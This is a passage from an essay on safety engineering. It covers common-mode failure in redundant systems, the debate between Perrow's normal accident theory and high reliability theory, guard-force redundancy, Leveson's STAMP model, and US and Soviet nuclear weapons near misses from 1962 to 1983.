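where the first term is the chance of a common failure and the second is the chance that all the devices fail separately. Take *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, so that each device fails one time in a hundred and a tenth of the failures are common. Two devices then fail together with probability 0.00108, and three with probability 0.00100. If the devices were fully independent, these figures would be 0.0001 and 0.000001.

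The second device cuts the risk by a factor of about nine. The third cuts the remaining risk by only 7 percent, and adding more can't bring it below *bp*, which is 0.001. An engineer who assumes the devices fail independently underestimates the risk by a larger factor with each backup, about elevenfold with two devices and a thousandfold with three.

Once there are two devices, reducing *b*, the share of failures that are common to all devices, usually helps more than adding a third device. If *b* is 1 percent, two devices fail together with a probability of about 0.0002. That is about a fifth of the lowest probability that any number of devices can achieve when *b* is 10 percent.

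Engineers try to make shared failures less likely by making backups differ from one another. They may use separate design teams, require different programming languages, or have instruments measure different things. Some aircraft, for example, calculate altitude from air pressure, radar and satellite signals. Downer reports that such diversity improves safety in experiments, but by less than full independence would. Designers with similar training tend to arrive at similar solutions, and if they all expect engines to hit only small birds, a swan can wreck any of their engines, however different the designs. Identical copies of a guidance computer or an AI reviewer lack even this partial protection.

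The common share is also hard to measure. Testing two devices together would show how often they fail together, but at the reliability that regulators demand, the tests would again take far too long. Engineers must therefore estimate *b*, and with several devices the final answer depends on this estimate more than on anything else.

Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) conclude in *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* that adding a redundant component generally still makes a system less likely to fail, even though redundant components rarely fail independently. In their view, the main question is whether the improvement justifies the cost.

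### When a safeguard does harm

The formula assumes that an extra device can at worst waste money. Perrow objected that safeguards could themselves cause accidents. The standard example is the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant. The zirconium was not a backup for anything, so the case supports Perrow's warning about added safeguards more than his criticism of redundancy.

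Downer uses a hypothetical aircraft to show how extra redundancy can increase risk. The aircraft can fly on one engine, and each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, independently of the others. One failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Adding engines makes it less likely that all of them will fail but more likely that at least one will explode. The total chance of losing the aircraft is 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four. Real engines are far more reliable, but Boeing has used the same reasoning to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines than it would be with more.

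Backups also need something to switch them on. A sensor must detect the first failure, and a computer or a person must decide how to respond. If engineers duplicate the sensor and the computer, they need another device to choose between the duplicates. Duplicating that device creates the same problem again, so at some point they have to rely on a single part.

Scott Sagan applied this reasoning to people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that the extra guards might make the facilities less secure and identified three ways this could happen.

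Each guard added to a force slightly raises the risk of common-mode failure, because the new recruit might be an insider who helps the attackers. A single insider who knows the patrol times and alarm codes could defeat the whole force.

Another is shirking, where people make less effort when they know that others are on duty. Psychologists have found a similar pattern among bystanders at emergencies. *Redundancy and Reliability* presents an economic model in which this free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Shirking has no equivalent in the engine example, because an engine does not run worse when another is beside it.

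Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking helped cause the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, and none noticed that some switches were upside down. But the reviewers may all have relied on the same faulty information, in which case this was a common-mode failure and greater effort would not have helped.

The third way is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Sagan feared that managers who felt secure behind a larger guard force would expand their hazardous operations. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 is a clearer example. Each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings. As Leveson and colleagues recount, the second seal helped convince managers that the shuttle would survive a launch in cold weather even if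 the first failed. The first seal failed, and its failure caused the second to fail too.

Norman also warns that people who care about their work may bypass safeguards that get in their way. They prop open a locked door if it slows them down, and write down a password if it is too long to remember. A new safeguard can therefore weaken an old one even when nobody is careless.

### The argument over guards

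Sagan showed that extra guards could make a facility less secure, but not that they would. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepts that guards affect each other's performance and adds that managers who expand a force quickly may make tired guards work longer hours, cut background checks and training, and hold down pay. Interviews with guards at some US nuclear plants suggested that all of this was happening.

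Bunn mainly criticizes the size of the effects. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had assumed that a single guard is 75 percent effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, which makes a force of six completely ineffective. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness to 85 percent of what it was, or to 95 percent in a milder version. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force in each case, assuming it fails only when every guard fails.

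| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a facility should stop at two guards. Under the mildest assumption, each extra guard still helps, but less than the one before. Nobody had public data to show which assumption was right, but Bunn thought multiplication was more plausible. Many facilities around the world employ large guard forces, so their managers evidently do not believe that six guards are useless.

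Adding guards can also improve security. Guards at several plants had told interviewers that they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. A force large enough to win might stand and fight, so each guard would become more effective as the force grew. A larger force can also protect itself against insiders by never leaving one person alone with a critical task. And a single traitor could decide the outcome when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when there are twenty guards.

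Bunn suggested settling the matter with evidence. US nuclear facilities already hold exercises in which mock attackers try to break in, and researchers could use them to compare guard forces of different sizes. But the exercises are a weak test of shirking, because guards know when one is taking place and will probably try harder than usual.

Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, argued that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security. A true backup can do the whole job alone, but one guard usually cannot stop a team of attackers. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Yellman divided related failures into those that spread from one part to another, as with the *Challenger* seals, and those with a common external cause, such as the volcanic ash.

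In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used a computer simulation to test Sagan's three mechanisms. An earlier conference version describes the setup in detail. A facility needs the work of ten guards but has only eight. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire more people until they feel secure or run out of money. This policy succeeds when none of Sagan's mechanisms is present.

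The simulation supported two of the three hypotheses, common-mode failure and shirking, though shirking alone did not make adding guards backfire. To represent common-mode failure, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers can properly supervise only ten guards, and that infiltration becomes much more likely when the force exceeds this number. Security rises at first but falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring still more guards, which lowers security further until they reach the budget limit.

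With shirking alone, the facility still reaches its target but wastes a lot of effort. In the conference version, each guard works at 70 percent of normal effectiveness when the force is 20 percent larger than necessary, and at 55 percent when it is twice as large as necessary. At these rates the facility needs about seventeen guards to do the work of ten. Shirking makes the infiltration problem worse because managers hire more people to make up for it.

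Managers who felt secure opened more risky facilities, which then needed more guards, and the numbers of facilities and guards grew together. This overcompensation did not make the system backfire, but the growth eventually brought the system to a point where infiltration could easily do serious damage. Starting with weaker terrorists only delayed reaching that point.

A simulation like this can show what follows from its assumptions, but not whether real guards behave this way. When Ghaffarzadegan let the managers' capacity to supervise grow along with the guard force in the model, security recovered to about its target level. So whether extra guards backfire may depend less on their number than on whether managers can still supervise them.

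### Were the safe organizations ever at risk of normal accidents?

Leveson and colleagues think both sides of the debate misunderstood the systems they were discussing. The Berkeley group presented its cases as proof that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems safely, but Leveson and colleagues reply that most of these systems were neither complex nor tightly coupled.

They argue that air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately decoupled it. The engineers divided the airspace into sectors, strictly limited how one controller hands an aircraft to the next, and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Perrow viewed air traffic control the same way, so its safety supports his theory.

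The carriers also had slack because the researchers observed them in peacetime, when crews could delay or divert aircraft and cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. It is safe to let a sailor abort a landing because the aircraft climbs away into a mostly empty sky. A pilot who aborts a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off from a crossing runway, and this has caused near misses. The pilot cannot know enough about the rest of the traffic to rule this out. Local authority works on the carrier because aborting a landing is almost always safe, whereas many systems have no comparably safe action.

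Agreeing on safety is also easier in peacetime. A carrier crew in training has little reason to take risks, but in war the need for speed may conflict with the safety of pilots and even of the ship. Most companies and agencies face such conflicts every day. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but employees had received screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for completing the International Space Station.

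La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". That is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity. The shuttle program was much closer to Perrow's description. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, some of them with backups, and at any one time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems.

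This criticism is persuasive for air traffic control and peacetime carriers, but less so for Diablo Canyon. A nuclear plant is Perrow's own model of a complex, tightly coupled system, so a good record there would challenge his theory. But one plant's record over a few decades is weak evidence, because he expected serious normal accidents to be rare.

Leveson and colleagues found one organization that clearly puts safety first, a US Navy program called SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help the crew recover from flooding. In 45 years the Navy had not lost a submarine in the program through a failure of the hull. But safety hardly conflicts with performance here, because a flooded submarine cannot carry out any mission. The Navy also has no competitors that could drive it out of business. A chemical company could learn from SUBSAFE but not simply copy it.

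### Remedies other than backups

Leveson and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic. They read him as arguing that every effort to make a complex system safer adds to its complexity, and they say he could believe this only because he treated redundancy as the sole engineering remedy. They rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety.

The best method is often to remove the hazard. If a factory replaces a toxic solvent with a harmless one, no combination of failures can poison its neighbors. Engineers can also leave out unnecessary functions, separate parts that do not need to interact, or fit an interlock, such as a switch that cuts the power whenever someone opens the door to high-voltage equipment. Plugs that fit only the correct socket prevent wiring errors without a warning light or second inspector. Most of these measures also make the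 system simpler.

Backup safeguards also don't require engineers to foresee every accident. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way a ship can sink. This is an important reply to Perrow's second premise, that designers cannot predict every combination of failures. They may not have to if one measure can prevent, or limit the harm from, a whole class of accidents.

The charge that Perrow considered only redundancy is exaggerated. He recommended splitting systems into modules and praised the redesign of air traffic control, both examples of decoupling. The criticism applies better to his claim that accidents are inevitable in certain industries, which takes the design of their systems largely as given. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers decide how much complexity and coupling a nuclear plant has. US plants resembled each other for political reasons, and other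 countries have built different designs.

Perrow could still reply that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, and Leveson and colleagues accept that this is why engineers do not always choose them. Knowing how to build a safer plant doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay for it. It may also be too late to change the basic design of a system that already exists.

### Accidents as failures of control

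Leveson's own theory of accidents starts by distinguishing reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. A factory that produces chemicals without interruption while poisoning its neighbors is reliable but unsafe. A system can also be safe without producing anything, as in the case of a factory that is never built.

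NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander even though every part worked as specified. When the spacecraft extended its legs during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which engineers knew was normal. The programmers had been told that this signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed. A second computer running the same software would have shut them down at the same moment.

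This is a problem for Perrow as well as for the Berkeley group, since he defined a normal accident as an interaction of several failures, and nothing in the lander had failed in the engineering sense. His definition still fits if "failure" includes design mistakes, but then it is harder to count the failures in an accident.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, engineers first identify the constraints that a system must obey, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then ask who or what enforces each constraint, from the equipment and its operators up to managers, regulators and legislators. Everyone in this hierarchy needs the power to act on the level below, feedback on whether the action worked, and an accurate picture of what is happening. An accident occurs when a failure, an outside disturbance or an unsafe interaction violates a constraint and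 nobody corrects it in time.

Dulac and colleagues apply the model to the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada, which made about 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The provincial government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and private companies took over the work. They had no legal duty to report bacterial contamination to the responsible ministries, so officials stopped receiving these reports and went on believing that the water was safe. Extra laboratories would not have prevented this if they too had no duty to report.

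The *Columbia* case also shows how a safe system can become unsafe over time. Dulac and colleagues describe a cycle in which successful launches raised expectations, which brought pressure to launch more often. Safety work delayed launches, so it lost priority. Accidents usually take a while to follow cuts to safety work, so managers could believe the cuts had done no harm and make more. Dulac and colleagues suggest breaking the cycle with safety standards that an outside body enforces, so that managers cannot relax them to meet a deadline.

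Investigators can use STAMP to decide where to look, which Perrow's chart does not help them do. At Three Mile Island, for example, they would examine the misleading valve indicator, because the operators lacked the accurate feedback that a sensor on the valve itself would have supplied.

The method has its own weaknesses. An analyst must decide which constraints matter and imagine how people could violate them, so the analysis can miss interactions that nobody thinks of. The theory behind it is also true almost by definition, since any accident shows that someone or something failed to control a hazard. A better test is whether engineers who use the method find more dangers than engineers who don't. Leveson and colleagues report applying it to real systems, including NASA's plan to return to the Moon. In their simulation of that program, rushing development shortened the schedule by less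 than 2 percent and made the design much less safe. This work shows that the method is practical, but a model's forecast does not show that it prevents accidents.

### Can either theory be proved wrong?

Perrow admitted that his chart of industries might be circular. In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues reproduce, he wrote that he might have inferred the complexity and coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. He thought a proper test would need more rigorous concepts and a set of systems he had not already examined.

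High reliability theory is also hard to disprove. An organization counts as highly reliable because of its good record, so if it then has a disaster, a supporter of the theory can say that it had stopped being highly reliable.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that accident frequencies don't match Perrow's chart. Commercial aviation is in the most dangerous part of the chart and has very few accidents, while mining and manufacturing are in safer parts and have many. But this comparison counts accidents of every kind, and Perrow expected normal accidents to be a small minority even in the most complex systems. Rockfalls can kill many miners, for example, but they are well understood and so are not normal accidents. In addition, the critics' examples of dangerous manufacturing are oil refineries and chemical plants, which Perrow classed as complex and tightly coupled.

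Researchers could test both theories by measuring the supposed cause before they look at the accidents. To test Perrow's theory, they could record from each plant's design how long operators have before a fault does damage and how many subsystems depend on the same equipment. If the complex, tightly coupled plants then had no more normal accidents than the others, that would be strong evidence against his theory. To test the Berkeley group's theory, they could choose organizations that use the practices it describes and follow them for years alongside similar organizations that don't.

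Such tests can show whether complexity raises the risk of accidents and whether good organization lowers it, and these claims may both be true. The tests cannot refute the claim that an accident will happen eventually.

Near misses are more common than disasters, but they can be interpreted in opposite ways. Leveson and colleagues observe that a reader could take Sagan's collection of nuclear near misses as proof of either luck or robust defenses. The 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule, Greenland, fits either view, since the bombs were in a violent accident but there was no nuclear explosion. To choose between the two, an investigator would need to know which safeguards remained to prevent a catastrophe and whether a single event could have disabled them all.

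## The safety record of US nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan collected nuclear near misses to test Perrow's theory against high reliability theory. No US weapon had produced an accidental nuclear explosion and no accident had started a nuclear war, so he could not compare the theories by counting disasters. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he instead asked what smaller incidents each theory would lead us to expect, and searched formerly classified archives for them.

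High reliability theory predicts that dangerous incidents will be few and that planned safeguards will stop them early. Perrow's theory predicts that there will be many near misses, that most will come from combinations of failures nobody planned for, and that some safeguards will cause problems themselves.

US nuclear forces were a hard test of Perrow's theory because they had plenty of money, strict discipline, layers of backup and firm civilian control, and their safety record seemed excellent. If dangerous combinations of failures kept occurring even there, good organization could not be enough to prevent them. Sagan later applied this argument to other countries in *More Will Be Worse*, his side of a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, writing that problems in the United States are likely to be worse elsewhere.

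US nuclear weapons are a hard case for Perrow's theory only because of how they are organized. Nuclear forces are very complex, and governments deliberately couple them tightly so that they can retaliate within minutes. Perrow would expect accidents in such a system. Near misses can therefore show that money and discipline are not enough to ensure safety, but without a simpler or slower arsenal for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the danger came from complexity and coupling.

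### October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. US forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle level of a five-step scale of military readiness. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, then went to DEFCON 2, one step below the level for nuclear war.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm, which automatically triggered alarms at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the klaxon signaling fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun because they knew there would be no practice drills at DEFCON 3, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of such incidents follows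 Sagan where accounts differ.

The intruder in Duluth was a bear. The commander at Volk Field telephoned Duluth and learned of the mistake. The aircraft were already starting down the runway when a car raced out and stopped them.

The wiring fault mattered so much because the crisis had put nuclear weapons on single-seat fighters and because drills were banned. Otherwise, the pilots might have suspected a drill and hesitated. In Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021), Sagan says that many steps would still have separated a takeoff from all-out nuclear war, but that a lone pilot in control of a nuclear weapon is risky in itself.

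At four in the morning on 26 October, an Atlas missile launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and flew over the Pacific. SAC had ten intercontinental missiles there for testing. Early in the crisis it secretly fitted nine with nuclear warheads but left the tenth as it was, because it was due for a test launch that week. The test went ahead without any further order from Washington. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's observation that senior officials, who were carefully watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba, did not know about the launch.

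The alert and the test program at Vandenberg each went as planned, and no equipment failed. But nobody considered how the two would look together to Soviet intelligence, which might have learned about the warheads and then seen a missile leave the same base. The incident counts as a normal accident in the making only if "failure" includes an oversight in planning. The lack of a Soviet early-warning satellite in orbit in 1962, rather than any US safeguard, prevented a misunderstanding.

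Two days later, just before nine in the morning, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, warned the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) of a nuclear attack. They said a missile from Cuba would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. They were running a test tape that simulated such a launch when a satellite came over the horizon, and the satellite seemed to confirm the simulated attack. The facility that normally told them about passing satellites had other duties during the crisis. Overlapping radars that could have contradicted the warning were not operating.

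Moorestown is the incident that best fits Perrow's description. A test tape, a satellite, a missing schedule and a gap in radar coverage were each harmless alone, and together they looked like a real attack. NORAD alerted its whole command, but the predicted impact time of 9:02 passed without an explosion, and the operators then explained their mistake. The lack of an explosion could serve as a final check only because nobody had decided to retaliate before then.

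Another false warning reached NORAD the same afternoon. A radar station at Laredo, Texas, which had just come into service, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD mistakenly attributed the report to Moorestown, which it considered more reliable, and Moorestown did not correct the error. By the time NORAD's commander heard about the warning, nobody had reported an impact, and he gave the warning little credence.

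In their rush to get the first Minuteman missiles ready, crews at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana created a risk of unauthorized launch. They would normally have kept the launch equipment and codes in separate storage, but no armed guards were available to escort the items, so they put everything in the silo. A single operator could then have launched a missile. *More Will Be Worse* describes this as a serious violation of the safety rules.

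### The bomber over Thule

The bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 was on a mission meant to prevent false alarms. The United States had built a radar station at Thule to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. If Strategic Air Command lost contact with the station, its commanders would not know whether equipment had failed or an attack had destroyed the station.

On the night of 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost contact with NORAD and all three of its distant warning stations. The lines supposedly followed independent routes, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. SAC alerted its bases, and bomber crews started their engines. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule then radioed the radar station there and reported that no attack had taken place.

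The bomber had proved useful as a check. SAC kept one circling over Thule even though NORAD had installed "bomb alarms", sensors that would signal the flash of a nuclear explosion. According to Sagan, SAC wanted to be certain of getting an accurate warning and to control its source. But the planes on this mission carried thermonuclear weapons, because they belonged to the force that SAC kept in the air at all times, ready to attack.

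On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out on the bomber. The crew bailed out before they could contact headquarters, and the empty plane flew over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles away. The conventional explosives in its nuclear weapons detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. At the time, the weapons' designers could not guarantee that an accidental detonation of those explosives would never set off a nuclear one.

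A nuclear explosion at Thule would have turned the bomb alarm red and cut off contact with both the base and the bomber. All three of SAC's sources of information would have indicated that Thule was under attack, because the bomber was both one of the sources and the cause of the explosion. According to Sagan, nobody at the Pentagon or SAC headquarters had imagined this. The map of bomber routes that the president had approved did not show a flight near Thule.

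The bomb alarms had already given a false warning in November 1965, when a power failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States. The alarms in the area should have turned yellow, the signal for a lost connection, but circuit errors turned two alarms in different cities red. It looked as if nuclear explosions had caused the blackout, and the command center of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert.

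Thule supports the claim that a safeguard can create a new path to disaster, but it does not prove that the bomber made a mistaken war more likely overall. The bomber resolved a real alarm in 1961, and that benefit would have to be weighed against the small chance that it would crash and cause a nuclear explosion close enough to mislead SAC. An unarmed plane could have provided nearly all of the benefit without that danger, so the choice of an armed one is hard to defend.

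### The training tape and the computer chip

By the late 1970s, satellites could detect the heat of a missile's engine within seconds of launch, and computers passed the warnings to several command posts. Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Somebody had fed a tape of simulated attack data into a NORAD computer mistakenly connected to the live warning system (Borning, 1987, *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*).

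The tape was convincing because it was made to look like a real attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president on board.

Senior officers held a Threat Assessment Conference, the second of three formal levels of discussion after a warning. According to Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, they checked the original satellite data and contacted the early-warning radars. Neither showed any missiles, so the officers canceled the alert after about six minutes.

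Seven months later, at 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at SAC headquarters showed two missiles coming from submarines, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had detected nothing. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from the Soviet Union itself, and the Pentagon's display began to show a submarine attack. The crews of about 100 B-52s started their engines, and the Pacific airborne command post took off from Hawaii.

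The fault was in a single integrated circuit in a computer that sent warnings from NORAD to the other command posts. To test the connection, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the circuit failed, it replaced the zeros with random digits. The designers had not included any of the standard methods for detecting errors in such messages.

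The officers doubted the warning because NORAD's own equipment showed no attack, and the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. They canceled the alert after three minutes and twelve seconds. NORAD left the equipment as it was, hoping the fault would recur, and it did three days later. A White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), says that some bomber crews started their engines again but the president's airborne command post did not move.

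This was closer to a component failure accident than the alarm at Moorestown, because one part failed and ordinary error checking would probably have caught the result. Borning was interested in how far the effects spread. Soviet forces might have noticed the bombers starting up and raised their own readiness, which US forces would have noticed in turn. He therefore treated the two countries' arsenals as one interacting system whose parts become more tightly coupled in a crisis. The Pentagon said it had seen no Soviet reaction, but an assistant secretary of defense declined to answer when reporters asked about the danger of such a spiral.

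### "Always" and "never"

Sagan did not blame these incidents on incompetence. Political leaders wanted the military to be able to destroy a huge variety of Soviet targets at any moment, even after a devastating attack on the United States, but never to have a serious accident or an unauthorized launch. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma", because measures that help a weapon always work when ordered can also make it easier to use by mistake. At Malmstrom, for example, putting the codes in the silo made the missile both quicker to launch and easier to misuse.

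Milan's blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the book's conclusion, in which Sagan wrote that the commands had less success than the public knew but "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed their problems to inherent limits on how safe any organization can be. He predicted that a serious accident would eventually occur unless the United States radically changed how it kept its arsenal.

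Sagan adds politics to Perrow's theory. Different parts of an organization pursue their own interests, as SAC did when it wanted its own source of warning from Thule. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to separate from an explanation based on incentives. Sagan found many more near misses than people had known about, but nobody can say whether the number was high for forces of that size without knowing how many alerts, flights and tests passed without trouble.

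### Did the safeguards work?

The same incidents also support a more reassuring reading, because something stopped every one of them. Borning, though alarmed by the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, agreed with most reviewers that the United States was "nowhere near" launching its missiles. The procedures gave people enough time to review the computer's output, and a second kind of sensor had to confirm an attack. As of 1987, nobody had ever called a Missile Attack Conference, a further formal step that would have brought in the president.

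A high reliability theorist could reasonably cite the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 as successes for the warning system. A satellite that detects heat and a radar that detects solid objects are unlikely to give the same false alarm at the same time, and neither depended on the tape that caused the 1979 alarm or the faulty circuit that caused the 1980 one.

The safety record is a much weaker defense of what happened in 1962 and 1968. At Moorestown, the second radar was off. At Volk Field, a phone call identified the error, but the pilots got the message only because a car reached them in time. When the missile was launched from Vandenberg, the Soviet Union had no satellite that could detect it. At Thule, the weapons happened not to produce a nuclear explosion, but their designers could not have guaranteed that. In these cases, whether the incident escalated depended partly or wholly on things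 that no US safeguard controlled.

Even the later successes came in relatively calm times. Borning thought officers would be less willing to dismiss a warning as a computer error during a war or a severe crisis. He cited the night of 5 November 1956, when British and French forces were attacking Egypt and the Soviet Union had threatened to intervene. US headquarters in Europe received four alarming reports, including unidentified jets over Turkey and a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria. The jets turned out to be swans, and the fighters were a much smaller escort for Syria's president. The other two reports also had innocent explanations, but together the four looked like the start of a war, and a senior US general reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes.

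As far as the public knew in 1987, US and Soviet forces had never been on high alert at the same time while their modern warning systems were in operation. Nobody can test the system under those conditions either.

### The deterrence reply

Kenneth Waltz thought that fear of retaliation would keep nuclear weapons safe. He argued that these weapons make war less likely and that their gradual spread is "more to be welcomed than feared." He wrote that nobody needs to wonder whether new nuclear states will take good care of their weapons, because "they have every incentive to do so." A warhead that accidentally struck another country could provoke nuclear retaliation.

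In a 1960 essay carried in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that decisions, not accidents, cause wars, though accidents can trigger those decisions. A government can therefore reduce the danger by constraining decisions as well as by preventing accidents. A leader who sees a doubtful warning has a powerful reason to wait, since launching on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. According to a list of Waltz's claims in Arms Control Wonk (2009), he also expected that if deterrence failed, both sides would be desperate to stop fighting quickly.

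Sagan replied that states are not single rational actors. In his view, weapons are in the hands of "imperfect humans inside imperfect organizations" (quoted in *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, The National Interest). These organizations have bounded rationality, meaning that limited information, time and computing power restrict how well they can decide. They rely on routines and divide work among units that each have only part of the information.

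The incidents support Sagan's view of what causes accidents. Fear of nuclear war could hardly have been stronger in October 1962, yet it did not lead anyone to find the bad wiring at Volk Field or cancel the test at Vandenberg. Incentives influence people when they know they are taking a risk, and the people involved in these incidents did not know they were.

Schelling's argument survives this objection, because a false alarm still has to persuade someone to launch. But that person needs enough time to decide and must understand the wider situation. On the night of 26 October 1962, a US spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off with orders to shoot it down. The US fighters that went to meet it carried nuclear missiles, which any of their pilots could have fired without approval from the leaders whose caution Waltz relied on.

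Deterrence also reduces the time leaders have to decide. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and radars detect it about halfway through the flight. Missiles from nearby submarines arrive sooner. A country that fears losing its own missiles on the ground may plan to launch them on warning, before the attack lands. Fear of retaliation makes leaders cautious, but the need to guarantee retaliation pushes them toward plans that leave only minutes for a decision.

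Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, argues that nuclear weapons have both stabilizing and destabilizing effects, and that the historical record alone is unlikely to settle which is stronger. He adds that a theory can make better predictions than its rival and still be a poor basis for policy. If Waltz were right about nearly every pair of nuclear states but wrong about one, that pair could fight a nuclear war.

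### What a clean record proves

The absence of an accidental nuclear war seems to favor the optimists, but *A Limit to Safety* (2023), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), compares this reasoning to that of a Thanksgiving turkey that infers from months of regular meals that it is safe. The comparison shows that a good record can mislead, but not how strong this record is as evidence of safety. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

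The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so two hostile nuclear powers have existed for 77 years without an accidental nuclear war. If the yearly risk is a constant *p*, the chance of 77 years without such a war is (1 − *p*)^77. The table shows this chance for several values of *p*, and the chance of at least one such war in the next hundred years.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 77 clean years | Chance of a war in the next 100 years |
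|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the record of no accidental nuclear war is enough to rule out only yearly risks above about 3.8 percent. If the risk were 1 percent a year, there would still be a 46 percent chance of a clean record. Ruling out a 1 percent risk at the same confidence level would require no accidental nuclear war until about 2247.

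The record is still modest evidence that the risk is low. Suppose that someone in 1949 thought nuclear war equally likely to have a yearly risk of 0.1 percent or 1 percent. After 77 years without one, that person should think the lower figure about twice as likely as the higher. That leaves a one-in-three chance that the yearly risk is 1 percent, which would make a nuclear war more likely than not within a century.

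Assuming a constant risk also favors the optimists, because the calm years are weak evidence of safety if nearly all the danger comes in severe crises. If there had been five such crises, for example, a clean record would rule out only a chance of war above about 45 percent in each. And if an accidental war would have killed everyone, any living observer would see a clean record, however high the risk had been. A smaller war, though, would have left many witnesses.

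Near misses can improve the estimate only if we know how close they came. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a one-in-100 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving them all was 82 percent. If each had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of surviving just seven was less than even. We cannot tell which figure is right by counting survivals, since 20 of them rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only an average risk above about 14 percent per incident. We also have to examine how each incident happened and what remained to stop it.

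### Evidence since 1993

Sagan worked mainly from US records, and much of the later evidence concerns the Soviet side. In 1987, Borning could not find out whether Soviet warning systems had produced similar false alarms, but they had. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that several missiles had left US bases. The sun, the satellite and the missile fields had lined up so that sunlight reflecting off high clouds resembled the flames of missile engines.

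Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, refused to pass on the alert because he reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Forden suggests that the Soviet command may also have distrusted data from such a new system, but fears that a report of hundreds of missiles might have led to a launch. Petrov relied on the size of the apparent attack, not on a second sensor like those that had reassured US officers in 1979.

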